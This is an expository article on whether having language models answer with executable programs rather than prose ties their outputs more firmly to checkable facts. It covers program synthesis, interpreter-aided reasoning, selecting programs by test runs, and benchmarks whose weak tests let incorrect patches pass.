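# Whether executable programs ground machine-learning systems better than natural-language outputs

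## What a program fixes that a sentence leaves open

Program synthesis means automatically producing a computer program from a statement of what the program should do. The statement may be a logical formula, a few examples or a request in ordinary language. The systems that do this today are often large language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. These models can also answer in prose. If asked which number in a column is closest to the average, a model can give a number directly, or it can write a short program that a computer runs to find the answer.

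The argument for programs is that a program does one definite thing and a machine can check what it does, so the output stays tied to rules and facts outside the model. Researchers call this kind of tie grounding, though they use the word in several senses. The strength of the argument depends partly on which sense is meant and partly on what a program fixes.

### One instruction, written twice

Take the instruction "give the number closest to the average". Here is one way to write it in Python, a widely used programming language:

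```python
from statistics import mean
def closest_to_average(numbers):
    average = mean(numbers)
    distance = lambda n: abs(n - average)
    return min(numbers, key=distance)
```

The first line imports a procedure for calculating a mean. The second names the function (a piece of program that takes an input and returns a result) and its input, a list of numbers. The third calculates the mean of the list, the fourth defines the distance between any number n and that mean, and the last returns the list item closest to the mean.

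A program is a text in a language whose rules fix what a machine does with it. The syntax rules determine which texts are valid programs. Without the colon at the end of the second line, for example, the code won't run. The semantics fix what a valid program does on every input. Changing `min` to `max` leaves the syntax valid, but the function then returns the number farthest from the average. An interpreter is software that runs a program by following the semantics of its language.

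The English version does not specify which average to use. Python's manual describes the arithmetic mean as "only one of many different mathematical averages", and the library that supplies `mean` also supplies the median (the middle value) and the mode (the most common value). For the list 1, 1, 3, 5, 20, the mean is 6, so the closest number is 5. The median is 3 and the mode is 1, and since both are in the list, using them would give 3 and 1 as the answers. The function always takes the mean, which may well be the wrong choice. The page on Python's *statistics* module warns that outliers strongly affect the mean, and a user who wanted a typical value from this list would probably prefer 3.

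The sentence also leaves ties unresolved. In the list 1, 3, both numbers are exactly one away from the mean. The function returns 1 for this list but 3 for the list 3, 1, because `min` keeps the first of several equal candidates. Hardly anyone who asks for the number closest to the average wants the order of the list to decide, but the code has to handle ties somehow.

An empty list has no average, so the `mean` procedure raises an error, which stops the function. A person given the English instruction would presumably reply that there is no such number. A different programmer might have returned zero, but a later calculation could then use that zero as a real reading. Stopping therefore looks safer, at least where nothing important depends on the program continuing to run.

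So the five lines of code settle three questions that the user may never have considered. One choice is sensible, one is arbitrary, and whether the third is right depends on what the user had in mind. The program is more definite than the sentence, but that alone does not make its answer right. A colleague given the sentence could have asked which average the user meant before starting.

The definition of a programming language can also leave some of a program's behavior open. The *Introduction* to Python's language reference explains that only the syntax and the splitting of text into symbols are formally defined. The rest is described in English, which leaves "room for ambiguities", so someone rebuilding Python from the manual would have to guess. The manual also lists several alternatives to the standard interpreter, CPython, and warns that each interpreter varies in some way from the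 documented language. The tie rule is one example of behavior that the manual once left open. Woodcraft (2010), in *Document 'stability' of builtin min() and max()*, observed that CPython returned the first of several equal items and asked the maintainers to guarantee this behavior. A week later, Hettinger (2010) added the guarantee to the manual in *r84822*. Until then, the function's answer for the list 1, 3 depended on how people had built the interpreter.

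A small language can define the behaviour of its programs completely. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) presents a language for manipulating text whose entire syntax and semantics fit into two short figures. Each expression turns a spreadsheet row into one string or a special "undefined" value, and a formal rule covers each construction, so every program has exactly one defined behaviour. A Python program has one defined behaviour only for a particular version of a particular interpreter and, if it consults a clock or a random-number generator, for particular values from those sources. Even with these conditions, the program's behaviour is far better defined than the meaning of the English sentence.

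### Specifications, tests and proofs

The code alone does not show whether the function is the right one. Checking that requires a specification, which states what the program must do. In the Stanford lecture *Code Generation*, Poesia lists the usual forms: a logical formula, another program that already behaves correctly, pairs of inputs and outputs, or a description in ordinary language.

A specification can itself be wrong, as an example from Poesia shows. Suppose the task is to sort a list, and the formula requires only that each item of the output be no larger than the next. A program that ignores its input and always returns the list 1, 2 satisfies the formula. Poesia rules this program out by also requiring that the output have the same length as the input and contain only items that occur in the input. But a program that turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1 still satisfies the revised formula.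 The formula must also require each item to occur as many times in the output as in the input, which is easy to forget because a human reader would assume it.

A test checks a program against its specification for one chosen input by comparing the program's output with the expected result. The function above passes the test "on 1, 1, 3, 5, 20 the function must return 5". If the user had the median in mind, the test would require 3, and the failure would show the user that the function uses the mean instead. A proof covers every input. For this function, one could prove that for any non-empty list of exact fractions it returns a member of the list, and that no other member is nearer to the mean. That proof would not help a user who wanted the median. Formal verification is a proof that a machine has checked, usually against a formal postcondition, which states what must be true when the program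 finishes.

### Three senses of grounding

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad brought the term "grounding" into this field in 1990, when he asked how the symbols in a machine could have a meaning of their own rather than one "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where every word leads only to more words. Others have since used the term more broadly. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) identifies five notions of grounding in the literature and argues that writers often conflate them. The argument for programs involves three, and only the last is Harnad's.

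Computational grounding means that fixed rules determine the answer from the written output, regardless of what the model would otherwise predict. The five lines above return 5 for 1, 1, 3, 5, 20, even if the model would have predicted 3 without them.

Evidential grounding means that someone has compared the output with data, tests or observations, and that the comparison could have shown it to be wrong. If a programmer runs a function and uses its results as the "expected" values in its tests, the function cannot fail those tests, so passing them is no evidence that it is right.

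Referential grounding means that symbols stand for the things in the world they are meant to stand for. If the five numbers are meant to be water levels in metres at five points on a river, but the 20 comes from a gauge that reports in feet, the function still returns 5. It also returns 5 if the name `average` is changed to `banana` throughout, because the interpreter uses names only to keep track of values. The gauges and the people who read them make the numbers river levels, and both are outside the program. Philosophers disagree about whether running a program can ever supply part of this link between symbols and the world.

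Each of the three can be present without the others. An untested function has computational grounding but no evidence behind it. A plain-English weather forecast has evidence behind it when the forecaster compares it with the next day's rain, even though no fixed rule leads from the words to the prediction. Much of the confusion about whether code "grounds" a model comes from demonstrating one of the three and claiming another.

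### The argument in four premises

An example in Gulwani's paper illustrates the argument. A spreadsheet user asked a forum for help extracting telephone numbers from untidy rows of text. Working from the user's first examples, an expert wrote a program that took the twelve characters after the first closing bracket. The user ran it on the other rows and found one with no bracket. The expert's second program found the first hyphen and took the three characters before it and the eight after. That failed on a row containing the name GEDA-MARY, where it would have produced "EDA-MARY 100". A third program searched for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters, and it worked on every row.

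In general form, the argument runs like this:

1. A program has a defined behaviour. Experiments that take the arithmetic away from a language model and hand it to an interpreter test how much this is worth, and so do comparisons between rules written in Python and the same rules in English.
2. Anyone with an interpreter can observe that behaviour. Systems that write many candidate programs, run them all and keep the ones that behave well depend on this premise.
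3. Observation exposes errors. The hard test here is to train a model on whether its programs pass, since the training then rewards any error that the checks miss. Formal verification tries to leave no room for such errors.
4. People or machines can correct the errors they have found. Programs that predict how an environment will respond put this to the test, because each failed prediction calls for a revision.

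The conclusion is that a system that answers in programs stays tied to something outside itself. The four premises don't establish this, because they concern only a program and its runs, while the conclusion is about the world. A further premise is needed to connect the runs to the world. The argument also assumes that someone can say what counts as an error, which is doubtful for tasks without an exact specification.

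Running a program may not expose its errors. Gulwani points out that the expert in the forum story could equally have written a program that accepts only digits in the pattern, or one that accepts only numbers beginning with 865. Those programs differ from the one the user took away, but all three may give identical results on the rows in the spreadsheet, which makes them what Gulwani calls observationally equivalent on that data. The user then can't tell which is right by running them on those rows, and the difference appears only when a row has another area code.

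A reader can also check a written answer against the facts and send it back for correction, as editors do. But the first premise does not hold for prose. Two careful readers may apply the same sentence differently, so observing how one of them applies it does not settle what the sentence requires. The advantage of programs begins with this premise and extends to the later ones only as far as each holds up.

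### From proofs to spreadsheets to prose

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) traces the goal of having machines write programs to the 1940s and 50s. An influential early approach treated synthesis as a branch of theorem proving. In *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, Manna and Waldinger (1978) began from specifications that state a program's purpose but not its method. For the whole-number square root of n, the specification requires an integer z such that z² ≤ n < (z+1)². If n is 10, z must be 3, since 9 ≤ 10 < 16. The system then has to prove that a suitable output exists for every legal input, and the proof must be constructive, meaning that it shows how to find the output. The program is derived from this proof, and where the proof splits into two cases, joining them produces an "if … then … else" in the program. To find the largest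 item in a list of two or more, for instance, one case covers lists whose first item is bigger than everything after it, and the other covers all remaining lists.

A program obtained this way satisfies its specification by construction, but the approach had serious drawbacks. The 1978 report described a framework with no implementation, although Manna and Waldinger (1979), in *Synthesis*, presented a running system, DEDALUS, that transformed specifications step by step. The specifications were a bigger problem. Poesia remarks that logical formulas are hard to read, write and check, and wonders whether it is often easier just to write the program.

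Gulwani studied spreadsheet help forums and found that users most commonly explained what they wanted with pairs of inputs and outputs. Gulwani's system therefore lets people specify a program by example. It searches a small text-processing language for programs consistent with the pairs, ranks them, and can ask the user about inputs for which those programs give different plausible outputs. Each round took less than a tenth of a second on average, and the system typically found the right program within one to four rounds. Microsoft shipped the work as part of Flash Fill in Excel 2013. Examples are easy to give, but infinitely many programs always fit them. Poesia gives the example of "Jan" becoming "January" and "Feb" becoming "February". Any person would infer the other ten months, but a program that handles only those two fits the examples just as well.

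Language models then let people specify programs in prose. Austin and colleagues collected 974 simple Python tasks, each with a short description and three tests, and gave 500 of them to models of up to 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Given 80 attempts per task, the largest model wrote at least one program that passed the tests for about 60% of the tasks. Current models are far stronger, but the errors are still informative because many came from the wording of the descriptions. One description asked for a count of the most common words in a dictionary, while the tests expected only the top four, in descending order. The researchers checked 100 tasks and edited the text or tests where necessary. The success rate was 63% on the original versions and 79% on the edited ones. In a separate trial on 50 tasks, people gave the model up to four one-sentence hints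 per task, and the share it solved rose from 30% to over 65%.

Some programs passed the tests but were wrong. One task asked for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Every program the model wrote deleted all occurrences, which was enough to pass because the test strings contained the character at most twice. The researchers wrote harder tests for 50 tasks and used them to estimate that about 12% of the apparent solutions were wrong.

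The largest model could write programs, but it was poor at predicting their results. When it was asked what a correct program would return on a given input, its accuracy never exceeded 29%, and it was 16% when the model saw only the code.

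## Leaving the calculation to an interpreter

A model that writes programs well but predicts their results badly can translate a question into code and have an interpreter run the code and return the answer. This is the simplest way to use programs as outputs. It relies on the first premise of the argument, which is that something other than the model can run a program because the program has a defined behaviour.

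### One word problem in prose and in code

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) used worked examples to show a model how to answer problems in code. They called the method program-aided language models, or PAL. One of the example problems was to find how much money Olivia has left if she starts with $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each.

The usual alternative is a chain of thought, reasoning that a language model writes in ordinary language before it answers. For Olivia it might read: "She starts with 23 dollars. Five bagels at 3 dollars each cost 15 dollars. 23 minus 15 is 8, so she has 8 dollars left." The model generates all of this, including the 15 and the 8, by predicting one piece of text after another. It rarely gets arithmetic this simple wrong, but nothing guarantees that the number after "cost" is the product of the two before it.

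In code, the same solution looks like this:

```python
dollars = 23
bagels = 5
price = 3
spent = bagels * price
left = dollars - spent
```

The numbers 15 and 8 do not appear in these lines. The model has to identify 23 as an amount of money and translate "apiece" into multiplication and "left" into subtraction. The interpreter then multiplies 5 by 3, stores 15 as `spent`, subtracts it from 23 and gets 8. The model's task would be the same if the price had seven digits.

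### The first results

Gao and colleagues tested the method with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Codex solved 65.6% of them with a chain of thought and 72.0% with programs. The researchers then built a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to 23.1% with a chain of thought but only to 61.2% with programs. The researchers also compared the prose reasoning on the original and harder versions of 25 questions and found it nearly identical in 16, so the errors came mostly from the arithmetic rather than the choice of steps.

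Large numbers can also make a sensible question absurd. If Olivia bought 5,817 bagels, the program would output −17,428 dollars as the amount she had left, while a person would point out that she can't afford them.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, developed much the same idea at about the same time. One of their reasons was that errors accumulate over repeated steps. If a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, it gets 50 in a row right with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about one time in 200. A program can express all 50 as a loop of a few lines. Across seven sets of word problems and financial questions, Codex averaged 56.7% with a chain of thought and 68.9% with programs. The gain was largest on company accounts, where the figures run into the millions; on one such set, FinQA, accuracy rose from 40.4% to 64.5%. GPT-4, a much stronger model, had less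 room to improve on GSM8K, where it rose from 92.0% to 97.2%, but it still rose from 58.2% to 74.0% on FinQA.

A simpler fix is to keep the prose and use a calculator to correct its arithmetic. With Codex on GSM8K, this raised accuracy only from 63.1% to 65.4%, while programs reached 71.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute the small gain to the rigid rule that matched the calculator's results to the text, because it missed many of the calculations.

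Writing programs also seems to have helped the model organise its solutions. When Chen and colleagues replaced descriptive names such as `price` with `a`, `b` and `c`, accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 71.6% to 60.2%. The interpreter runs both versions the same way, so the names must have helped the model write the right program. When the model had to write the whole solution as a single equation, accuracy was only 45.8%.

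This approach works only if the model can code. Gao and colleagues found that text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model, solved 26.5% of GSM8K problems with a chain of thought but 8.6% by writing programs.

### Separating the code from the interpreter

An executed program differs from a chain of thought in both what the model writes and what computes the answer. Code might help because it makes the model reason more carefully, or only because Python doesn't make arithmetic mistakes.

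Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to separate the two by having Codex write the program and then state the result itself. Codex solved 23.2% of GSM8K this way, compared with 72.0% when Python ran the program and 65.6% when Codex reasoned in ordinary prose. The worked examples went straight from the finished program to the answer, so the model never wrote down a value like Olivia's 15 before using it. A chain of thought does write it down, which probably explains much of the difference between code and prose, so the low score doesn't show that code is a bad medium for reasoning.

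Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, ran a fairer test with three routes to an answer:

- On the prose route, the model reasons in ordinary language, and its instructions forbid code.
- On the simulation route, the model writes a Python function, works through it in words and gives the result.
- On the Python route, a real Python interpreter runs exactly the same function.

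The model works out the answer itself in both the prose and simulation routes, writing prose in the first and code in the second. The Python route uses the same code as the simulation route, except that a Python interpreter executes it instead of the model.

The 40 tasks included arithmetic, sorting, searching text, finding paths through networks, and NP-hard problems, for which no known method stays fast as the problem grows. There were 1,113 problems, and six models attempted each one three times on every route, giving 20,034 three-way comparisons. The models were Mistral's Codestral-2508 and Mixtral-8x22b-Instruct, Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and 2.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

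| Tasks | Prose | Code simulated by the model | Code run by Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 17.21% | 17.37% | 48.84% |
| Basic arithmetic (3 tasks) | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| NP-hard problems (6 tasks) | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |

Switching from prose to simulated code gained 0.15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.61, so there may have been no effect. Running the same code in Python gained 31.47 points, with an interval from 29.20 to 33.71. Python helped all six models, by 23.5 to 36.9 points.

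Every route, including those that used the interpreter, scored zero on ten of the 40 tasks, among them sorting and scheduling tasks. This is odd, since models like these can write a sorting function. The cause may be the form of answer the tasks expected.

### Where the 31 points come from

Tong and colleagues break the gap down with a short calculation. Call a program good if running it gives the right answer, and bad if it gives a wrong answer or none. The Python route fails exactly when the program is bad:

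Python error = P(bad)

On the simulation route the model can slip while working through a good program. Let e be the probability of that. It can also reach the right answer despite a bad program, and r is the probability of such a recovery. The simulation route therefore fails when the model slips on a good program or does not recover from a bad one:

simulation error = P(good) × e + P(bad) × (1 − r)

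Subtracting the first line from the second cancels P(bad) and leaves:

simulation error − Python error = P(good) × e − P(bad) × r

Python is therefore the better choice whenever slips on good programs are more common than recoveries from bad ones. In the experiment, Python was right and the simulation wrong in 33.08% of cases, while the reverse happened in 1.61%. The accuracies of the two routes fix the remaining cells:

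| | Simulation right | Simulation wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python right | 15.76% | 33.08% | 48.84% |
| Python wrong | 1.61% | 49.55% | 51.16% |
| Total | 17.37% | 82.63% | 100% |

Subtracting 1.61 from 33.08 gives 31.47, the gap between the two routes. This match only confirms the arithmetic, because the formula balances for any data. The sizes of the two terms are more informative. When given a good program, the models got its result wrong about 68% of the time (33.08 out of 48.84). When given a bad one, they still found the right answer about 3% of the time (1.61 out of 51.16). Even that 3% probably overstates their ability to repair bad code, because a model may have ignored the program and answered from the question.

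So the gain came from executing the code, and writing in code added nothing measurable by itself. The code was still necessary because Python can't run English. But these results don't support the idea that models reason better in code.

Tong and colleagues also argue that code keeps everything useful in prose reasoning. In their proof, they assume that prose consists of the content of the code plus irrelevant variation in wording, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. They tested the claim by having models translate programs back into prose, then giving that prose to a model along with the question. In the main test, the translated prose helped about as much as reasoning written in prose from the start. But in a follow-up with Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 5.7 to 13.3 points lower, depending on how many examples the translating model was given, so it may well lack some useful information.

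The six models were mostly small or old by 2026 standards. In a smaller trial on 350 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 41.43% when it simulated its code and 54.01% with Python, a gap of under 13 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.42% and 77.54%, but these scores are hard to compare because they cover only 158 and 138 of the problems. The formula predicts a smaller gap for better models, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has a lower e. If e fell to zero, Python would have no advantage. In the main experiment, though, Python's lead grew as the numbers got longer and the tables larger, so a stronger model may just reach its limit on larger problems.

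All 40 tasks also had a single correct answer that a program could compute, so we can't infer from the experiment how the three routes would compare on a question such as which of two apologies sounds more sincere.

### What causes the answer

Besides improving accuracy, running the program lets the reader see where the answer came from. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction. A chain of thought can look convincing without being faithful. In one GSM8K example, the model answered 0, a number that appeared nowhere in its written reasoning. Even when the reasoning and the answer agree, the model may have reached the answer some other way.

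Changing `price` from 3 to 4 in Olivia's program always changes the answer from 8 to 3. But Lyu and colleagues point out that a user who corrects a chain of thought and asks the model to answer again may still get the wrong answer, because the answer doesn't have to follow from the text.

Their own system works in two stages. A language model first translates the question into a mixture of English comments and code, and a solver runs the code. The solver is a Python interpreter for word problems. For other tasks it may be a planner or an engine for Datalog, a language for stating facts and logical rules. With Codex, the system beat an ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten sets of questions. It scored 72.3% against 63.3% on GSM8K, and 58.9% against 48.5% on a test that asks how two people in a short story are related.

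The guarantee covers only the second stage. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation stage remains opaque, since the program shows how the answer follows from the code but not why the model wrote that code. The English comments have no guarantee either, because the interpreter skips them. A line commented as adding up the cost of the bagels could do something else. In the word-problem prompts, each comment listed the earlier steps it depended on, so the researchers could check whether the code used them. Discarding the programs that failed this check mostly lowered accuracy, by up to 5.9 points, so some programs with right answers evidently did not do what their comments described.

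A bad program can also produce a right answer. Lyu and colleagues had people with programming experience check programs that had produced correct answers. They judged 92% of the programs for word problems entirely correct, but only 66.7% of those for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts. Some of their objections to the StrategyQA programs turned out to be mistaken. Still, bad reasoning is often right by luck when there are only two possible answers. For example, one question asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success. The model correctly answered yes, but one of its steps listed Afghanistan and India as parts of Pakistan.

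### Exact answers to the wrong question

Once the interpreter does the calculating, most of the remaining errors come from translating the question into code. If the question had said "five bagels for $3", without "apiece", Olivia would have $20 left. A model that still wrote `bagels * price` would get $8, even though the interpreter's arithmetic was correct.

Chen and colleagues examined 198 failures on questions about financial reports. In 47% of them the program used the wrong values, for instance by taking a figure from the wrong place in the report. In 33% the values were right but the calculation was wrong, and in 15% both were wrong. They judged the remaining 5% to be correct after all. They call the first kind "value grounding" errors. In the terms used here, these are failures of referential grounding, since a name in the program stands for the wrong thing in the report. Running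 the program does not correct these errors, which Chen and colleagues note are also common in chains of thought.

Most of these errors give no warning. When Tong and colleagues sorted the failures on their Python route, about 30% were syntax errors, crashes or timeouts, which a system can detect and respond to by trying again. In the other 70%, the program ran to the end and returned a wrong answer.

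*Logic-LM* (2023) applies the same division of labour to logic problems and describes its reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". By Lyu and colleagues' definition, a mistranslated program can still be faithful, because it shows exactly how the wrong answer came about. A reader who checks the program can find the missing "apiece", which the answer 8 alone does not reveal.

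### Choosing between code and prose

Code is the wrong choice for some questions. On StrategyQA, Codex scored 72.5% with a chain of thought but only 63.0% with Lyu and colleagues' programs. This was partly because Codex wrote poor Datalog, and syntax errors made up 29% of the errors they examined. But many of the questions are hard because they require knowledge, which an interpreter can't add. To decide whether a pear sinks in water, for example, the model provides the densities of pears and water, and the program only compares them. If the model gives a wrong density, the program compares the wrong numbers. Later systems let a program pass some of its steps back to the model to judge.

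Models now often mix reasoning in words with running code. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that alternate between the two over several rounds. Developers have also started to train models to do this by rewarding them for correct final answers (*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, 2026). In *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025), ordinary models without such training, given an interpreter and a few examples, matched or beat models that had been expensively trained to reason at length. The ordinary models planned in prose and used code for exact calculations, searches and checks.

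The model must then decide when to use the interpreter, and models are not very good at this. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes an experiment on mathematical questions in which weaker models such as GPT-3.5 used the interpreter more often and scored higher as a result. The stronger models may have relied too much on their own arithmetic.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, studied the decision to use a tool by giving four small open models a calculator and 4,000 arithmetic problems. They counted a problem as needing the calculator if the model got it wrong at least once in ten attempts without one. By that standard, the models made the wrong choice on between 26.5% and 54.0% of the problems. Qwen3-8B used the calculator needlessly on 38.2% of the problems and failed to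 use it when needed on only 3.5%, which wastes a little time but loses few correct answers. Llama-3.2-3B made the more serious mistake, going without a calculator it needed, on 39.0%, though some of those answers may have been right anyway because the standard is strict. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could often tell which arithmetic problems needed the calculator. Most of the wrong choices arose because the models didn't act on that information.

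Larger models have similar trouble with tools in general. According to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), leading models that had only irrelevant tools available still called one about 20% of the time. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested seven models with a calculator and with web search. The calculator was free and exact, but the models still had to work out which calculation the question required and write it as a valid expression. On a web-search task, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 out of 1 without searching, 0.86 when it had to search every time and 0.85 when it could choose whether to search. Taking the better of the no-search and always-search results for each question, with hindsight, would have given 0.94. Some of that difference is luck, since GPT-5.5's answers vary between runs and this method always counts the better one.

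## Using test runs to select among candidate programs

Wu and colleagues chose the better of two results for web search with hindsight, which requires knowing the right answer. A system that answers with programs can often choose without hindsight by writing several, running each on a few cases whose answers it already has, and keeping those that get them right. This method is called generate-and-test, and it relies on the second premise of the argument, that anyone with an interpreter can observe what a program does.

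In the earlier example, a user asks for the "average" but means the median, and the only test is that the list 1, 1, 3, 5, 20 must return 3. A model writes 50 versions of the function, and the interpreter runs them all. The system discards the versions that use the mean, because they return 6. If no version passes, the system can show the model the list, the expected 3 and the actual 6, and ask for another batch. AlphaCode, a 2022 Google DeepMind system, worked this way on a large scale. According to *EPOCH* (2026), it generated programs, then filtered, grouped and ranked them by how they behaved on generated test inputs.

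### What more samples can buy

If a system samples 50 programs and each independently has a 5% chance of being correct, at least one will be correct about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). But on average only 2.5 of the 50 are correct, so a system that picks one at random is still right only 5% of the time. The extra samples help only if the system can reliably identify a correct program.

The calculation also assumes that the 5% applies to every task, which is rarely true. In *Grounding Data Science Code Generation with Input-Output Specifications*, Wen, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested a 62-billion-parameter model on requests from data-science notebooks. With five attempts per request, the model wrote at least one correct program for 27.75% of them. If all the requests were equally hard, that would mean a success rate of about 6.3% per attempt, and twenty attempts would solve about 73%. Twenty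 attempts actually solved 37.47%. The model had almost no chance on many of the requests, so sampling more programs for those helped little. Over half of the requests were also underspecified, and sampling more programs can't reveal which table layout the user wanted.

### Choosing by agreement, and with help from a compiler

Test runs can help select a program even when nobody has supplied the expected answers. In *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022) ran every candidate on a small number of inputs, treated programs with the same outputs as equivalent, and picked one from the largest group. This consistently beat methods that chose without running the code. Agreement is harder to count in prose, because two explanations can differ in every sentence and still mean the same thing, whereas running two programs on a given input shows whether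 they agree on it.

But the vote only shows how the model usually interprets the request. If five of ten programs use the mean, three the median and two the mode, the method picks the mean, whatever the user wanted. Even a unanimous vote can be wrong. In the character-deletion task from Austin and colleagues, all the model's programs made the same mistake, so they would have agreed on any input.

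A compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions and rejects invalid code, can also guide the search. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) gave a system an English description of each line of a C++ program, along with some tests. A translation model proposed up to 100 versions of each line and assigned each a probability. The system then tried combinations of these lines, starting with the most probable, until one compiled and passed the tests.

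In the researchers' three-line example, the most likely versions of the lines have probabilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, so the first program tried has a probability of 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.084. It fails to compile because it uses an undeclared variable. Plain search finds a working program on its fourth attempt. If a second model correctly identifies the middle line as the source of the error and lowers the probability of the version just used there, the search succeeds on its third attempt. The second model is useful because the compiler's error message gave the wrong line number 21.7% of the time.

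With a budget of 100 compilations per program, search raised the success rate from 25.6% to 44.7%. Compilation errors caused 88.7% of the failures during the search. These errors are easy to find because the compiler can report them without any knowledge of the task. But a program counted as a success only if it also passed hidden tests that the search never used.

### How much a passed test proves

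A short calculation shows why hidden tests matter. Call a program bad if it gives the wrong output on more than a fraction ε of the inputs it will meet in use. Suppose the tests are independent random draws from those same inputs. A bad program passes one test with probability below 1 − ε, so it passes m tests with probability below

(1 − ε)^m

That holds for a single program chosen before anyone looks at the tests. A search considers many programs and keeps whichever one passes, so the question becomes whether any bad program passes. A program is stored as a string of bits, and the number of strings with at most L bits is

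1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^L = 2^(L+1) − 1

Adding up the chances for all of them can only overstate the chance that at least one bad program passes, which gives the bound

P(some bad program of at most L bits passes all m tests) ≤ 2^(L+1) × (1 − ε)^m

Take L = 100 and ε = 0.1, and ask for 95% confidence, meaning that the right-hand side must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

m ≥ (101 × ln 2 + ln 20) / −ln 0.9 = 73.00 / 0.1054 ≈ 692.9

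A set of 693 tests is enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that every program of up to 100 bits that passes them all is wrong on at most a tenth of inputs. But at eight bits per character, 100 bits is only twelve characters of code. The five-line function that finds the number closest to the average has 168 characters, or 1,344 bits.

| Programs the search could have returned | Tests needed (ε = 0.1, 95% confidence) |
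|---|---|
| One program, chosen in advance | 29 |
| 50 programs, written before the tests are used | 66 |
| Any program of up to 100 bits | 693 |
| Any program of up to 1,344 bits | 8,877 |

Sampling 50 programs and filtering them once therefore takes fairly few tests. Using the failures to generate more programs is riskier, because the later programs depend on the tests and the second row no longer applies. The first row applies again to the final program if it is checked on tests that were not used in the search.

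Three tests are far too few for any row of the table. A program that is wrong on 10% of inputs passes three random tests with probability 0.9³, or 73%. Systems do still find correct programs from three examples, but mostly because the prior, meaning how likely each program was before anyone ran a test, already favored those programs.

Suppose again that 5% of a model's programs are correct, and that each incorrect program fails on 10% of inputs. After three tests, correct programs make up only 6.7% of the survivors. If each incorrect program instead fails on 90% of inputs, only one in a thousand of them passes all three tests, and 98% of the survivors are correct. Three tests are therefore enough if correct programs are common to begin with or if the incorrect ones fail on most inputs.

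Gulwani's spreadsheet system got its prior from a small language and a ranking that favoured plausible programs, while a language model gets its prior from the code it was trained on. The examples don't supply the prior in either case. This weakens the claim that passing a few tests grounds a program in the facts, since much of the confidence in the program comes from the model.

The bound covers the worst case for random tests, but programmers choose their tests. A well-chosen test can rule out as many wrong programs as hundreds of random ones. In the deletion task, a single string with three copies of the character would have exposed every wrong program. But chosen tests can also miss a whole class of inputs, and adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

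### Wrong programs that pass

Researchers have measured how often this happens by writing better tests and rerunning old solutions on them. EvalPlus, an early example from 2023, added 80 times more tests to established collections of short programming tasks, including the one by Austin and colleagues, and showed that the original tests were insufficient.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) did the same for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in Python software projects. A system receives the project's code and the report and must write a patch (a set of code changes) that fixes the problem. The tests mostly come from the developers who originally fixed each problem, and were meant to check that one fix rather than to tell every right patch from every wrong one.

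In one task from the Django project, a patch had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, but their test tried only the password "secret", which is already text. Yu and colleagues found 25 patches that left out the conversion and still passed, though they would fail for a password stored as a number. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a different gap in Django's tests, which checked the output of one text-processing function but never ran the later code that handles web addresses. A patch that fixed only that function could therefore pass.

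To find such gaps, Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 write tests for code near the fix that the old tests never reached. GPT-5 also wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the tests, and then wrote tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 best systems on the public leaderboard. The top system dropped to fifth place, with its score falling from 78.80% to 62.20%.

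Manual inspection showed that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks wrongly required details of the developers' own fix, which a different but correct patch might lack. The researchers corrected these tests and included the tasks in the 19.78% figure. Excluding the tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, about 15%, so the result doesn't depend on the corrections.

The true figure could also be higher, since the measured figure depends on how thoroughly someone looks for errors. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier attempt, found weak tests in only 26 of the 500 tasks, where it judged 15.7% of the passing patches wrong. Yu and colleagues found 251 tasks in which at least one wrong patch had passed. Harder tasks did not have better tests. On part of SWE-bench Pro, where the best system solved only 45.89% of tasks, the stronger tests cut scores by an average of 16.46 points, compared with 14.56 on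 the easier set.

Yu and colleagues also read 100 of the rejected patches. The logic was wrong in 47, and 35 handled the main case but missed others. These are the errors that a few typical tests are least likely to reveal. One response is to evaluate the tests themselves. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) collects correct and incorrect patches for the same problem and scores a set of tests by whether it distinguishes the correct patches from the incorrect ones.

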